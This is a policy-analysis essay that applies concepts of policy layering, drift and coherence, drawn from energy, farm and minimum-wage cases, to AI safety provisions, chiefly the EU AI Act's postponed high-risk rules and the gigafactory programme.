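# Safety provisions in pro-growth AI strategies: drift, conflict and gaps in the EU, UK, US and China

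## How policies added at different times work together or against each other

Governments in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China want artificial intelligence to spread quickly through their economies, and all four have adopted measures meant to limit the harm it can do. Many of these measures concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as writing and programming. Developers train these models on very broad data, and other companies build them into their own products. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not count the next.

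Legislatures, ministries and agencies wrote these measures in different years and for different reasons. This is normal in government, and political scientists have long studied it in older fields such as pensions, air pollution, energy and farming. They use the term policy mix for all the goals and instruments that bear on one field, whether or not anyone designed them together. An instrument is anything a government uses to reach a goal, such as a tax, a ban or an inspection.

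A safety provision is a rule, body, test or commitment meant to reduce harm from AI. A growth instrument is a subsidy, exemption, deregulatory order, duty or target meant to speed up AI development or use. Governments sometimes link the two directly, for example by making public support depend on meeting a safety requirement, which is known as conditionality. The US Congress used conditionality in 1984, when it tied part of the states' federal highway money to a minimum drinking age of 21. More often the two exist without a direct link, and whether one weakens the other has to be checked case by case.

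### Layering, replacement and conversion

The terms for slow policy change come from the study of institutions, where most scholars had looked for change during upheavals. Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) instead starts with the British House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary landowners that the early Labour Party meant to abolish. The chamber survived, but a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers (members who cannot pass on their seats) in 1958, and Labour removed most of the hereditary members around the end of the century. These small steps together came close to a revolution, and by 2006 the chamber had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

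Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck had already sorted such changes into types in 2005, and researchers who study policy mixes adopted four of those types.

Layering means adding new goals or instruments on top of old ones without removing the old ones. The life peers of 1958 are one example. A new layer can change how the old one works. Howlett, Mukherjee and Rayner illustrate this with the US Clean Air Act in a chapter of the *Routledge Handbook of Policy Design* (2018). Congress passed the act in 1970 and in 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which strip sulphur from the exhaust gas, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. New plants became more expensive, cleaner coal lost its cost advantage, and owners had a reason to keep running old, dirtier plants that needed no scrubbers. Each decision made some sense when Congress took it, but together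 they prolonged some of the pollution that the act was meant to reduce.

Replacement means removing an old policy and putting a new one in its place. In 1996 the US Congress replaced the main federal cash programme for poor families with fixed grants to the states and time limits on benefits. Replacement is uncommon because the people who benefit from existing policies defend them, though it is the kind of change politicians like to announce.

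Conversion means using an existing instrument for a purpose it was not made for. Thelen's best-known example is German apprenticeship. In 1897 the imperial government gave chambers of artisans control over training, partly to build up a conservative class of small master artisans as a counterweight to the socialist labour movement. Industrial firms and unions later took over much of this arrangement, and today employers and unions jointly manage it to supply industry with skilled workers.

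### Drift, and what a frozen minimum wage loses

Drift is harder to see because the rule's text stays the same. The rule loses effect because circumstances change and no one updates it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea in work on American social policy in 2004. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives two examples that recur in almost any field: a benefit or standard that is not linked to inflation, and a regulator whose number of inspectors does not keep up with the activity it inspects.

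The US federal minimum wage shows how large the effect can be. Congress last raised it in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and set it as a cash amount with no link to prices. The US consumer price index stood at 215.4 that month and at 324.8 in September 2025, with the wage still at $7.25. The buying power of the later wage, in 2009 dollars, is therefore

7.25 × (215.4 ÷ 324.8) = 4.81

and the loss is 1 − (215.4 ÷ 324.8), or about 34%. To buy what it bought in 2009, the wage would have had to be $10.93. Congress took a third off the minimum wage without a vote. Many states have higher minimums of their own, so the 34% measures how far the federal rule has weakened, which is not the same as how far low-paid workers have fallen behind.

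Those state minimums illustrate another of Galvin and Hacker's findings. When a rule drifts and its opponents can block an update, the people harmed by the drift look for another venue. What they build there is usually second-best because it has to work around a rule that is still in force. Galvin and Hacker trace this through labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and their cases also show that drift can shrink or expand a policy. Labour law and health coverage shrank in effect, while welfare and disability insurance grew beyond what their designers had planned.

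Galvin and Hacker say that drift does not have to be intentional. Legislators may lack a majority for an update or have other priorities. Political scientists are most interested in cases where those who benefit from drift deliberately block an update, which is easier and much less visible than repealing the law. Drift is most likely where parties are polarised, many actors hold a veto, and the law has no automatic updating, such as indexation to prices. Drafters control only the last of these conditions.

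### Coherence, consistency and congruence

Knowing how a policy mix changed is not enough to tell whether its parts work together. Early advice on combining policies was simple. In 1952 the economist Jan Tinbergen argued for about as many instruments as goals, though he knew that real policies rarely match goals so neatly. The Canadian political scientists Bruce Doern and Seymour Wilson later argued that governments do, and should, start with the mildest instrument, such as a study or a statement of intent, then spend money, and regulate only if that fails. Critics replied that some governments start with strict measures.

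Michael Howlett and Jeremy Rayner set out three tests for policy mixes that have since become standard, and explain them in *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (2013). The goals of a mix are coherent if a government can pursue them together. Its instruments are consistent if they support one another. The mix is congruent if the goals and the instruments fit each other.

Forestry illustrates the difference. A government that wants both to protect wildlife habitat and to raise timber harvests has a coherence problem, whatever instruments it chooses. If it pays landowners to leave old trees standing but taxes land that produces no timber, its instruments are inconsistent. If it wants only to protect habitat but offers a harvest subsidy and cheap logging licences, its instruments are consistent because both encourage logging, but the mix is incongruent because they work against its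 goal.

In 2007, Howlett and Rayner combined the tests of coherence and consistency in a table and linked each of the four combinations to a process by which policy mixes change. Kern and Howlett (2009), in *Implementing Transition Management as Policy Reforms*, applied the same four processes to Dutch energy policy. The table below uses the definitions in Howlett and Mukherjee's handbook.

| | Consistent instruments | Inconsistent instruments |
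|---|---|---|
| Coherent goals | Replacement: a mix redesigned as a whole, with the best chance of reaching its goals | Drift, in their sense: the goals are new, and the old instruments no longer serve them |
| Incoherent goals | Conversion, in their sense: the instruments are new, but the goals they serve still clash | Layering: clashing goals and clashing instruments pile up together |

The phrase "in their sense" is needed because Howlett and Rayner use "drift" and "conversion" differently from Hacker and Thelen. In the handbook chapter, drift means that the goals change while the instruments stay the same, whereas Hacker uses it for a rule that stays the same while the world around it changes. Conversion in the handbook means that the instruments change while the goals stay the same. This is nearly the reverse of Thelen's meaning, in which people put an existing instrument to a new purpose.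 Howlett and Rayner's usage also varies, since their 2013 definitions are close to Hacker's and Thelen's, and the handbook's example of drift, a tax benefit with no link to inflation, fits Hacker's definition better than the handbook's. From here on, drift and conversion have Hacker's and Thelen's meanings except in the table.

Cairney (2025), in *Why perfect policy coherence is unattainable (and may be ill-advised)*, makes a more basic objection to the tests of coherence themselves. The paper combines the requirements for a coherent policy found in 705 texts listed by two earlier reviews: a clear and agreed problem, top priority for solving it, full participation, matching instruments, resources, measurable success and durability. No government could meet them all, and some conflict, since strong central direction and real participation from below are hard to have at once. Cairney adds that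 fragmentation has benefits, because separate departments build up expertise, small circles of officials can trust each other, and divided authority gives more elected and professional bodies a legitimate say. Faus Onbagi and Dombrowsky (2026), in *Constructing policy (in)coherence in Germany's energy transition and impacts on (in)equality*, similarly complain that studies often treat coherence as a yes-or-no property that is good in itself.

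A policy mix with both growth and safety goals will nearly always be somewhat incoherent, so pointing out incoherence tells us little. A government could make its mix coherent by dropping the safety goal. The three tests help find where trouble is likely, but a growth instrument damages a safety provision only if it causes the provision to cover less, bind less, or have less money and staff.

### Patching and packaging

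If layering tends to produce the worst cell of the table, the obvious cure is to start again and design the whole mix at once, choosing instruments that strengthen each other. Policy scholars call this packaging. The alternative is patching, which means repairing an existing mix piece by piece. The term comes from software, where companies fix flaws in programs that people are already using.

For a long time, most of the literature on policy design favoured packaging, openly or by assumption. Howlett and Rayner think this misunderstood how governments work. Except in wholly new fields or after a collapse, designers inherit a mix of instruments that they cannot throw away, and each instrument has a constituency that will fight for it. Patching gets round this obstacle, since people who would resist the removal of their instrument may accept a new one beside it. A well-chosen addition can also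 ease problems in the mix, for instance by adding inspection to a voluntary scheme, and a small new instrument may in time attract supporters away from the old ones and become the main one.

Howlett and Rayner's later work with Mukherjee describes limits to this argument. Good patching requires a government to know how its instruments interact, which takes more analysis than designing policy from scratch. Governments without that capacity tend to stretch old instruments to cover problems they weren't designed for. Howlett and Mukherjee's handbook gives the example of British food policy, in which governments added food safety, obesity and climate goals to an older concern with supply. Each addition then creates tensions that call for another. The table is therefore a poor guide when applied mechanically, because clever and careless patches both count as layering and differ only in their effects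 on the rest of the policy mix.

### What counts as evidence

When a safety rule looks weak and there is also a growth plan, it is easy to blame the plan by calling the weakness "drift" or "conflict". *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) observes that drift is especially open to this use, because it concerns inaction that is difficult to see and is therefore hard to demonstrate.

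Identifying drift requires measuring a provision's reach at two dates. Reach is whatever the provision was supposed to deliver, such as buying power for a minimum wage, the share of risky products covered for a licensing rule, or the number of sites per inspector for a regulator. The text must be the same at both dates, since a change to the rule itself is not drift, and the change in circumstances that reduced its reach must be identified. The US federal minimum wage easily meets these conditions when prices have risen and Congress has left the law unchanged. Finding out whether anybody wanted the result also requires a record of proposals to update the rule and of who stopped them.

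A growth instrument conflicts with a safety provision when it reduces the provision's reach, enforcement or resources. Showing a conflict requires evidence that links the instrument to the reduction. Suppose a ministry gives an aviation regulator a new duty to promote growth, and inspections fall by a fifth the following year. The timing suggests a conflict but does not establish one, since the regulator may have lost staff or the airlines may have retired old aircraft. Minutes showing that managers cited the duty when they cancelled inspections would establish the link. An exemption is easier to trace because the legal text itself removes part of the provision's reach. The evidence is stronger if a similar provision that no growth instrument touched kept its strength over the same years.

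Drift and conflict can occur together. Suppose 50 inspectors oversee 500 factories, ten each. The government subsidises the industry and the number of factories doubles, but nobody hires more inspectors, so each now oversees twenty. The inspection law has drifted, because it stayed the same while the number of factories grew. The subsidy also conflicts with the law, but only to the extent that it caused the growth. If 300 of the 500 new factories would have opened without the subsidy, it accounts for the other 200, or four of the ten extra factories per inspector.

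A gap is an activity that carries the risk but falls under no safety duty. To find one, researchers list the activities that could cause harm and check them against the duties in force. For example, a hygiene law might cover restaurants but not people who cook at home and sell through a delivery app. If such sales were already common when the law passed, the gap existed from the start and drift did not cause it. If they became common later, drift opened the gap. Growth policy contributed only if someone left the activity out of the law, or kept it out, to help the trade. The check should also include general law, since a seller of spoiled food may be liable under ordinary consumer law.

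Provisions can also become stricter. A voluntary commitment may become a binding rule because of an accident or a scandal, or because government followed the sequence Doern and Wilson described, starting with mild measures and adding force when they failed. A study that looked only for weakening would miss these changes.

### Other reasons why a provision weakens

Even a convincing link between growth policy and a weaker safety provision needs testing against other explanations. Four are common enough to check in every case.

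A government may postpone a safety provision because it is not ready. A rule that refers to technical standards cannot work well until those standards exist, and a licensing system needs staff to read the applications. Postponement is then sensible, and a government with no interest in growth might do the same. Unreadiness explains a one-year delay fairly well if the missing standard is a year away, but there is another reason if the delay continues after the standard is finished or the government cuts duties that never depended on it. A growth-minded ministry can also cause the unreadiness itself, for example by refusing to pay for the staff.

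Another possible explanation for a repeal is that the rule was badly made. The 1977 scrubber requirement raised costs for cleaner plants, and even a legislator who cared only about clean air could have voted to repeal it. Evidence for this explanation would include criticism from people who share the rule's purpose and a replacement that would do the same job better. The explanation is weaker when the only critics are the firms bound by the rule and nothing takes its place.

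Foreign pressure is a third possibility. A trading partner may threaten tariffs unless a government drops a rule that burdens the partner's exporters, and the government may give way regardless of its own growth plans. It therefore matters whether officials proposed the change before or after the threat. Ministers may also cite foreign pressure to justify a change they already wanted, so public statements alone are weak evidence, and drafts from before the threat are better.

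Finally, a change of government may explain why a safety provision weakened. New ministers often undo their predecessors' work simply because their predecessors did it. If a new administration removes safety provisions in several fields, including fields where it has no growth programme, partisanship explains the removals better than any growth instrument does. A change of government can't be the cause when a provision weakens under the same ministers who adopted it, which makes a growth instrument likelier.

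## What happened when protective goals were added to energy and farm policy

Governments built energy and farm policy to secure supplies and support producers, and added environmental goals much later. Researchers and public auditors have since tracked what happened to those goals, which makes the two fields a useful comparison for AI policy, where most safety provisions are only a few years old.

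### The Dutch energy transition

Since the Second World War, and especially since the oil crisis, Dutch governments have wanted a reliable and affordable energy supply. In the 1990s they added the goal of making it renewable, according to a review of the country's energy policy by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2015).

The national environmental plan of 2001 went further and called for a "transition", a change in the whole system by which the country produces and uses energy. Loorbach and Kemp, in *Innovation policy for the Dutch energy transition*, trace transition management to this plan. In this method, a government agrees on a long-term goal with companies, researchers and campaign groups, lets them try several ways to reach it on a small scale, and expands the ones that work.

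The Ministry of Economic Affairs ran the energy part. It appointed a transition manager in 2001 and, in 2005, a task force of 17 people from public and private organisations, chaired by the head of Shell's Dutch company. The older instruments, including energy taxes, voluntary efficiency agreements with industry and a liberalised energy market, stayed in place beside the new project.

In their 2009 study of this mix, Kern and Howlett included every goal and instrument that the International Energy Agency had analysed in its reviews of the Netherlands. They also drew on 27 interviews from the first half of 2006, including ten with researchers and four with ministry officials. Transition management was supposed to replace parts of existing policy, but they found that the ministry had added it on top. The goal of rebuilding the energy system was added to those of low prices and a competitive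 market, while the instruments chosen for the older goals remained in force. They therefore judged the mix incoherent.

Everyday policy diverged from the project on renewable electricity, for example. In 2006 the task force published its plan for the transition. That August, the ministry closed its main subsidy for renewable power to new projects because it expected existing ones to meet its 2010 target. Companies that were helping the ministry plan for the long term lost a subsidy that would have paid for part of the plan.

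Kern and Howlett base their conclusion on one country, and they decided themselves which goals clashed. Their typology already pairs layering with clashing goals, so finding the two together supports the theory less than it seems to.

Other assessments partly agreed. Kemp, Rotmans and Loorbach were more favourable in *Assessing the Dutch Energy Transition Policy*, as one would expect from the approach's designers, but they also thought established players had too large a role. The Netherlands Court of Audit called for more coherent choices in *More coherence needed in energy policy* (2015), but it was judging energy policy as a whole, so its report does not show that the transition project caused the lack of coherence.

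The Netherlands adopted a transition policy early, but renewables supplied only 4.5% of its final energy consumption in 2013, against an EU target of 14% for 2020. *Implementing the EU 2020 Climate and Energy Package in the Netherlands*, the Norwegian report that gives these figures, attributes the slow progress partly to the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, which had a strong interest in cheap energy, and partly to a policy tradition that put cost-effectiveness first. Both would have slowed renewables even if the ministry had designed a fully coherent policy mix.

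### Green conditions on farm payments

The EU's Common Agricultural Policy (CAP) at first supported farmers by keeping prices high, which encouraged them to produce more than the market could absorb. By the early 1980s, public stores were filling up and the budget was out of control. *Three decades of policy layering and politically sustainable reform* (Daugbjerg and Swinbank, 2016) traces the seven reforms between 1984 and 2013.

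Europe's farm policy reforms can be divided into two layers. The first turned most price support into direct payments from taxpayers, which gradually stopped depending on how much a farmer produced. Trade negotiations drove this change, since other exporting countries objected to Europe's subsidised surpluses. The second layer, from the late 1990s, tied the payments to environmental and other public-interest rules. The policy's core purpose was still to support farm incomes.

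Daugbjerg and Swinbank argue that the reforms lasted because the layers supported each other. Direct payments exposed the cost of farm support, which high prices had hidden, and the environmental conditions gave the public a reason to accept that cost. Slow reform also gave farmers time to write off old investments. The US Congress tried to phase out a large share of farm support with a single act in 1996, but two years later it was making emergency payments because crop prices had fallen.

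The 2013 reform was a good test of the argument. Trade talks had stalled, which removed much of the outside pressure. The European Parliament had gained more power over the CAP, and its agriculture committee was conservative. Several governments wanted a strong CAP, and France had attacked the separation of payments from production. Even so, legislators reversed only a little of the earlier reforms and kept the environmental conditions.

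Daugbjerg and Swinbank acknowledge that they could not directly show that layering caused this durability. They rely on two indirect signs, the limited reversal in 2013 and the limited opposition from farm groups after each reform from 1992 to 2008. Both signs also fit a simpler explanation, that farmers had little to fight because they kept most of the money.

The 2013 reform also introduced a payment called greening, which rewarded farmers for growing several crops, keeping permanent grassland and setting aside land for wildlife. The European Court of Auditors' *Greening* (2017), which examined the payment's first two years, put its cost at €12 billion a year, or 30% of all direct payments and almost 8% of the EU budget. Legislators had moved the money from other direct payments, so total spending on farmers hardly changed.

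The conditions were easy to meet. A farmer with 40 hectares of arable land had to grow at least three crops, with no more than 30 hectares under the largest and no more than 38 under the largest two. The farmer also needed the equivalent of 2 hectares of ecological focus areas, for which EU law allowed 19 types of land use. A farmer who already grew 27 hectares of wheat, 9 of barley and 4 of beans met the crop rule without changing anything. In countries that counted nitrogen-fixing crops, the beans could also satisfy the ecological rule. At the average rate of €80 a hectare, this farm received about €3,200 a year.

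The auditors estimated that greening changed farming practice on only about 5% of EU farmland. Most of the money paid farmers for what they would have done anyway. If payments of about €80 a hectare had covered all farmland evenly, the EU would have spent about €1,600 a year (80 ÷ 0.05) for each hectare on which farming changed. The payment was also meant to support incomes, so this figure is not the price of the environmental gain alone.

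Much of the scheme's weakness dates from its drafting. In 2011 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, warned that farmers given a menu of options would choose what they already did. It proposed that each farm preserve its own grassland and keep ecological areas on 7% of its arable land. The Parliament and the member states lowered the share to 5%, widened the menu, and let governments monitor grassland across a whole region or country. The auditors concluded that the risks the Commission had warned about had largely come true. The Commission contributed to the problem by never setting measurable targets.

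The auditors based these findings on legislation, data, interviews with authorities in five member states, a desk review of ten more, and their own checks on farm payments. They could measure changes in farming practice much better than changes in nature, because nobody had good baseline figures for soil or farm wildlife and two years would have been too short to see much recovery.

The political scientists Daugbjerg and Swinbank asked whether the reforms survived, while the auditors asked whether the reforms changed farming, so their conclusions sound different. A condition that costs farmers little is likely to survive but unlikely to change farming much.

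### Finland and the UK: a more favourable view of patching

Kern, Kivimaa and Martiskainen, in *Policy packaging or policy patching* (2017), reached a more hopeful conclusion about adding to existing policy. They used policy databases, government documents and 19 interviews to study energy-saving policies for buildings from 2000 to 2014. They tracked which goals and instruments governments added and removed, and judged whether the goals were coherent and the instruments consistent.

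The UK added 50 instruments and removed 22. Kern and colleagues thought that this turnover created uncertainty for firms and households and slowed innovation, although the mix became more comprehensive. They found no major conflict between the instruments but found tension between the goals. The government wanted energy prices to reflect the cost of carbon while keeping bills affordable, and it wanted new homes to be both cheap and zero-carbon.

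Finland's mix was steadier, with 35 instruments at the end of 2014, at most 16 of which dated from after 2006. Kern and colleagues classified Finland as a case of replacement, combined with careful patching that made new instruments reinforce old ones. They concluded that deliberate patching can work, as Howlett and Rayner had argued, and that it is closer to how policymakers actually work than designing a whole package at once.

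Kern and colleagues classified the UK as a case of drift. In their version of the table, drift means clashing goals with consistent instruments, a combination that Howlett and Mukherjee call conversion. Capano and Howlett (2019) complain about such inconsistent labels in *The State of Policy Instrument Analysis*. Kern and colleagues' observation that the new goals fitted poorly with the old ones is more useful than the label.

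The study covers two countries and one policy field. It uses coherence and consistency as a proxy for likely results, so it does not show that Finnish buildings saved more energy because the Finnish policy mix was better designed. Its judgement of coherence is also debatable. Insulation cuts both bills and emissions, so the UK's goals clash only when the government tries to save carbon by raising prices.

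Vincent (2017), a response to the study under the same title, is more critical of the UK. Vincent, a former senior civil servant who worked on British energy efficiency from the mid-1970s, says that the instruments were generally too weak and did not run long enough, that inexperienced officials kept replacing those who had learned the job, and that up to 2001 the departments had no system for finding out which schemes had worked. Vincent and the study come from the same research group at Sussex, but the criticism concerns something the study's method could not capture, since a policy mix can look consistent on paper while builders install the insulation badly.

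A later UK case is closer to the conflict that concerns AI policy. The government had planned since 2006 to require all new homes to be zero-carbon from 2016. In July 2015 the Treasury dropped the requirement in a plan to raise productivity, as part of its measures to speed up housebuilding. The change of government only partly explains the decision, since the Conservatives had also led the previous coalition, which kept the target.

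### When a weak condition becomes a stronger rule

The farm case suggests that researchers should compare early drafts of a safety provision with the adopted text. A comparison of greening in 2015 and 2017 would have shown no weakening, because legislators had done most of the weakening before the scheme began. The Dutch case suggests asking who runs the new layer, because a ministry responsible for both cheap energy and the transition can let the newer goal give way without announcing it.

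Layering can also lead to stricter rules. In 1999 the EU allowed member states to tie farm payments to environmental standards. In 2003 it made this compulsory, and farmers who broke the standards could have all their direct payments cut, usually by 1% to 5%. After the 2017 audit the Commission accepted the substance of the auditors' recommendations, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Greening unlikely to improve environment*. In 2023 the EU dropped the separate green payment and required farmers to meet similar conditions to receive their ordinary payments in full. Farm ministers would probably not have accepted the 2023 rules in 1999.

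In 2024, after months of farmers' protests, the EU loosened the stricter conditions. It dropped the duty to leave 4% of arable land unproductive and exempted farms of up to ten hectares from checks and penalties under the conditions. The income payments remained intact. This fits Daugbjerg and Swinbank's view of layering as a way to preserve the core of a policy, but the durability they found in 2013 did not extend to every part of the newer layer.

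Dutch energy policy also became stricter when the 2019 Climate Act set binding targets for cutting emissions by 2030 and 2050. The transition project may have helped by getting companies and officials used to the idea, but a strong rival explanation is a 2015 court order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, that required the state to cut emissions faster. The IEA's *The Netherlands* warns that more recent decisions, such as a lower tax on natural gas and the end of a planned heat-pump requirement, could slow progress again. The consultancy CE Delft had much better data than Kern and Howlett, but its *Climate policy synthesis study* could not determine how much Dutch climate policy had reduced emissions or how effective the policy mix was as a whole.

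## European Union: the postponed rules for high-risk AI systems

The EU had funded AI research for years, but its first major AI law, the AI Act of 2024, was a safety law, and most of its growth programme came afterwards. Energy and farm policy developed in the opposite order, with protective goals added late. On 27 July 2026, a law postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk uses came into force, six days before those rules would have started.

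### What the Act demands

The AI Act bans a few practices, leaves most AI systems largely unregulated, and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including biometric identification, exam marking, hiring, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions. Annex I lists existing EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under these laws if it is a product they cover, or a safety component of one, and the product must be checked by an outside body. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

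A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must look for foreseeable harms, such as ranking women lower, and reduce them for as long as the product is on the market. It must check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, make the software keep logs, tell employers how accurate it is, and let a person overrule it. The software must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing and incidents. Employers must have trained people oversee the software and must tell applicants that they use it. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

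The Act does not define an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Since 1985, EU legislators have usually written only the essential requirements for products and left the technical detail to standards bodies, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat its product as meeting the duties the standard covers.

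Standards are voluntary, so the duties could legally apply without them, but their absence hurts some providers much more than others. Sellers of hiring software check their own products either way. Providers of biometric identification and many makers of regulated products may do so only if they have applied standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to check products, and member states were late in setting up that system too.

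### Standards that missed two deadlines

In May 2023, a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

Several things slowed work on the standards. The drafters started while legislators were still changing the bill, and they had to reach consensus. The international AI standards they could build on dealt mainly with risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is about risks to the people AI affects. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let drafts skip a final round of voting to save time.

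According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's citation became applicable. The standard covers only the quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The seller of hiring software can use the standard to organise its testing, but not to find out how accurate the software must be. The standards for the other subjects were still in development in October 2026.

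The Commission could foresee the delay. Seven of its officials follow the drafting committee as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. It has since proposed a new standardisation law to replace the 2012 one. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology.

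Who writes the standards is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the standards bodies dealing with AI were heavily skewed towards the tech industry. It then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not keeping the process open and accountable. In a decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration but urged more transparency. The inquiry did not address whether industry experts had stalled the standards to win a postponement.

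### What the Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council of national ministers did so on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. Secondary accounts sometimes give different dates, and Parliament's own timeline puts the adoption on 29 May.

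| Rule | Under the 2024 Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the uses in Annex III | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the Act | Equivalent rules in machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Staff's AI literacy | Firms take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Firms take measures to support its development |
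| "Nudifier" apps | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The duties for hiring software and the other listed uses start 16 months later than planned, and those for products start 12 months later. The requirements are largely unchanged.

The legislators changed the AI literacy duty for reasons unrelated to standards. From February 2025, firms that sell or use AI had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The legislators explained in the preamble that the old duty burdened smaller firms in particular. The Commission had wanted to go further and replace the firms' duty with one on itself and national governments to encourage firms to train their staff.

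A provider may decide that its system, although used for a purpose listed in Annex III, poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk duties. The Commission also proposed dropping the requirement that these providers register their systems in a public EU database. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the registration form.

The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. If it misses that date, AI-controlled machines will meanwhile be subject only to the machinery law's existing, narrower AI requirements, such as limits on what self-learning control systems may do. The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency, though any component whose failure would endanger people still counts.

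The Omnibus makes other parts of the law stricter. The ban on nudifier apps covers AI that makes realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent, and a parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has no adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Legislators added it after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women around the turn of 2026. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act, power to inspect and fine providers that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models.

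### What older systems escape

The postponement delays the high-risk rules and also exempts more systems from them. The Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the Omnibus specifies that this exemption covers the whole type and model. A company that sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027 may therefore sell the same version to thousands of other employers in 2030 without meeting any of the high-risk duties. If it sold the first copy in January 2028, every copy would have to comply.

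The 2024 Act already contained the exemption, with a single cut-off date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the cut-off to the new start dates, 16 months later for the uses in Annex III and two years later for regulated products. The duties for regulated products were delayed by one year.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. A welfare office's fraud-detection tool from 2025 will therefore have to comply, while a private bank's credit-scoring tool from the same year may never have to. Data protection law, anti-discrimination law and the Act's bans apply to both throughout.

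Nobody knows how many systems will keep the exemption. A big enough update ends it, and companies often retrain and update AI software. This limits the harm the exemption can do, but it also gives companies a reason to leave an old system alone when a redesign would make it fairer or safer. The 1977 US scrubber requirement for new coal plants gave owners a similar reason to keep old plants running.

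### The growth programme beside the Act

In September 2024, a month after the Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on competitiveness that the Commission had asked for. Draghi called for €750 billion to €800 billion in additional investment a year and argued that the EU's many technology laws held back young companies. The AI Continent plan, published in April 2025, covered computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in industry, and promised to make the AI Act easier to comply with.

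Its largest item is a set of AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Euronews (2025) reported a plan for four or five, at a total cost of €20 billion, with about 30% (€6 billion) from public sources. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals from 16 member states, according to the European Commission. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026, three days after the Omnibus took effect. It aims for at least seven sites, with up to €10 billion of EU and national money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. The cost per site has barely changed, at a little over €4 billion, but the public contribution has grown by up to two-thirds. EuroHPC JU (2026), the joint body through which the EU and member states buy supercomputers, already oversees 19 smaller AI factories.

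Money on this scale could carry safety conditions, as EU farm payments carry environmental ones. The stated objective of EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) is to select the consortia that will build and run the sites and to buy computing time from them. That objective includes no safety requirement. The closest thing in the wider programme is a €25 million call for better cooperation between AI factories, in which EuroHPC JU names "trustworthiness and compliance" as something to promote. This aim applies to one project, worth less than a thousandth of the gigafactory budget, and does not make anyone else's funding depend on safety. Contracts for the gigafactories are due in 2027, so governments could still add conditions. High-risk systems trained there will have to meet the Act from the new dates, like any others.

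### Why the rules were late

The official explanation for the delay is that the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The record supports much of this. CEN and CENELEC had missed the first deadline before the campaign for a pause reached its height, and the work was clearly hard. The Commission's proposal also tied the delay to readiness. The duties for Annex III would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and those for products twelve months after, but no later than the dates now in the law. If the Commission had only wanted to please industry, it would have had little reason to allow the duties to start before those dates.

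By contrast, the Act's duties for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, under the same growth programme and despite heavy lobbying. These duties had no harmonised standards either, but a code of practice was ready to use instead.

But unreadiness does not fully explain the postponement. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", an official substitute for standards, when the standards bodies miss a deadline. It could have started on them after August 2025, though it might not have finished in time. Legislators also postponed duties that need no technical standard, such as the employer's duty to tell applicants about the software. They dropped the link to readiness too, so the duties will not apply until December 2027 even if all the standards arrive early that year. Fixed dates do give companies certainty and protect the rules against indefinite delay.

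Governments were also responsible for some of the unreadiness. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and they later voted in the Council for a delay that they justified partly by the lack of authorities. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026 but were still a draft in June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by the law firm Arthur Cox. This doesn't show that anyone delayed the work on purpose, and small countries in particular struggle to hire people who understand AI.

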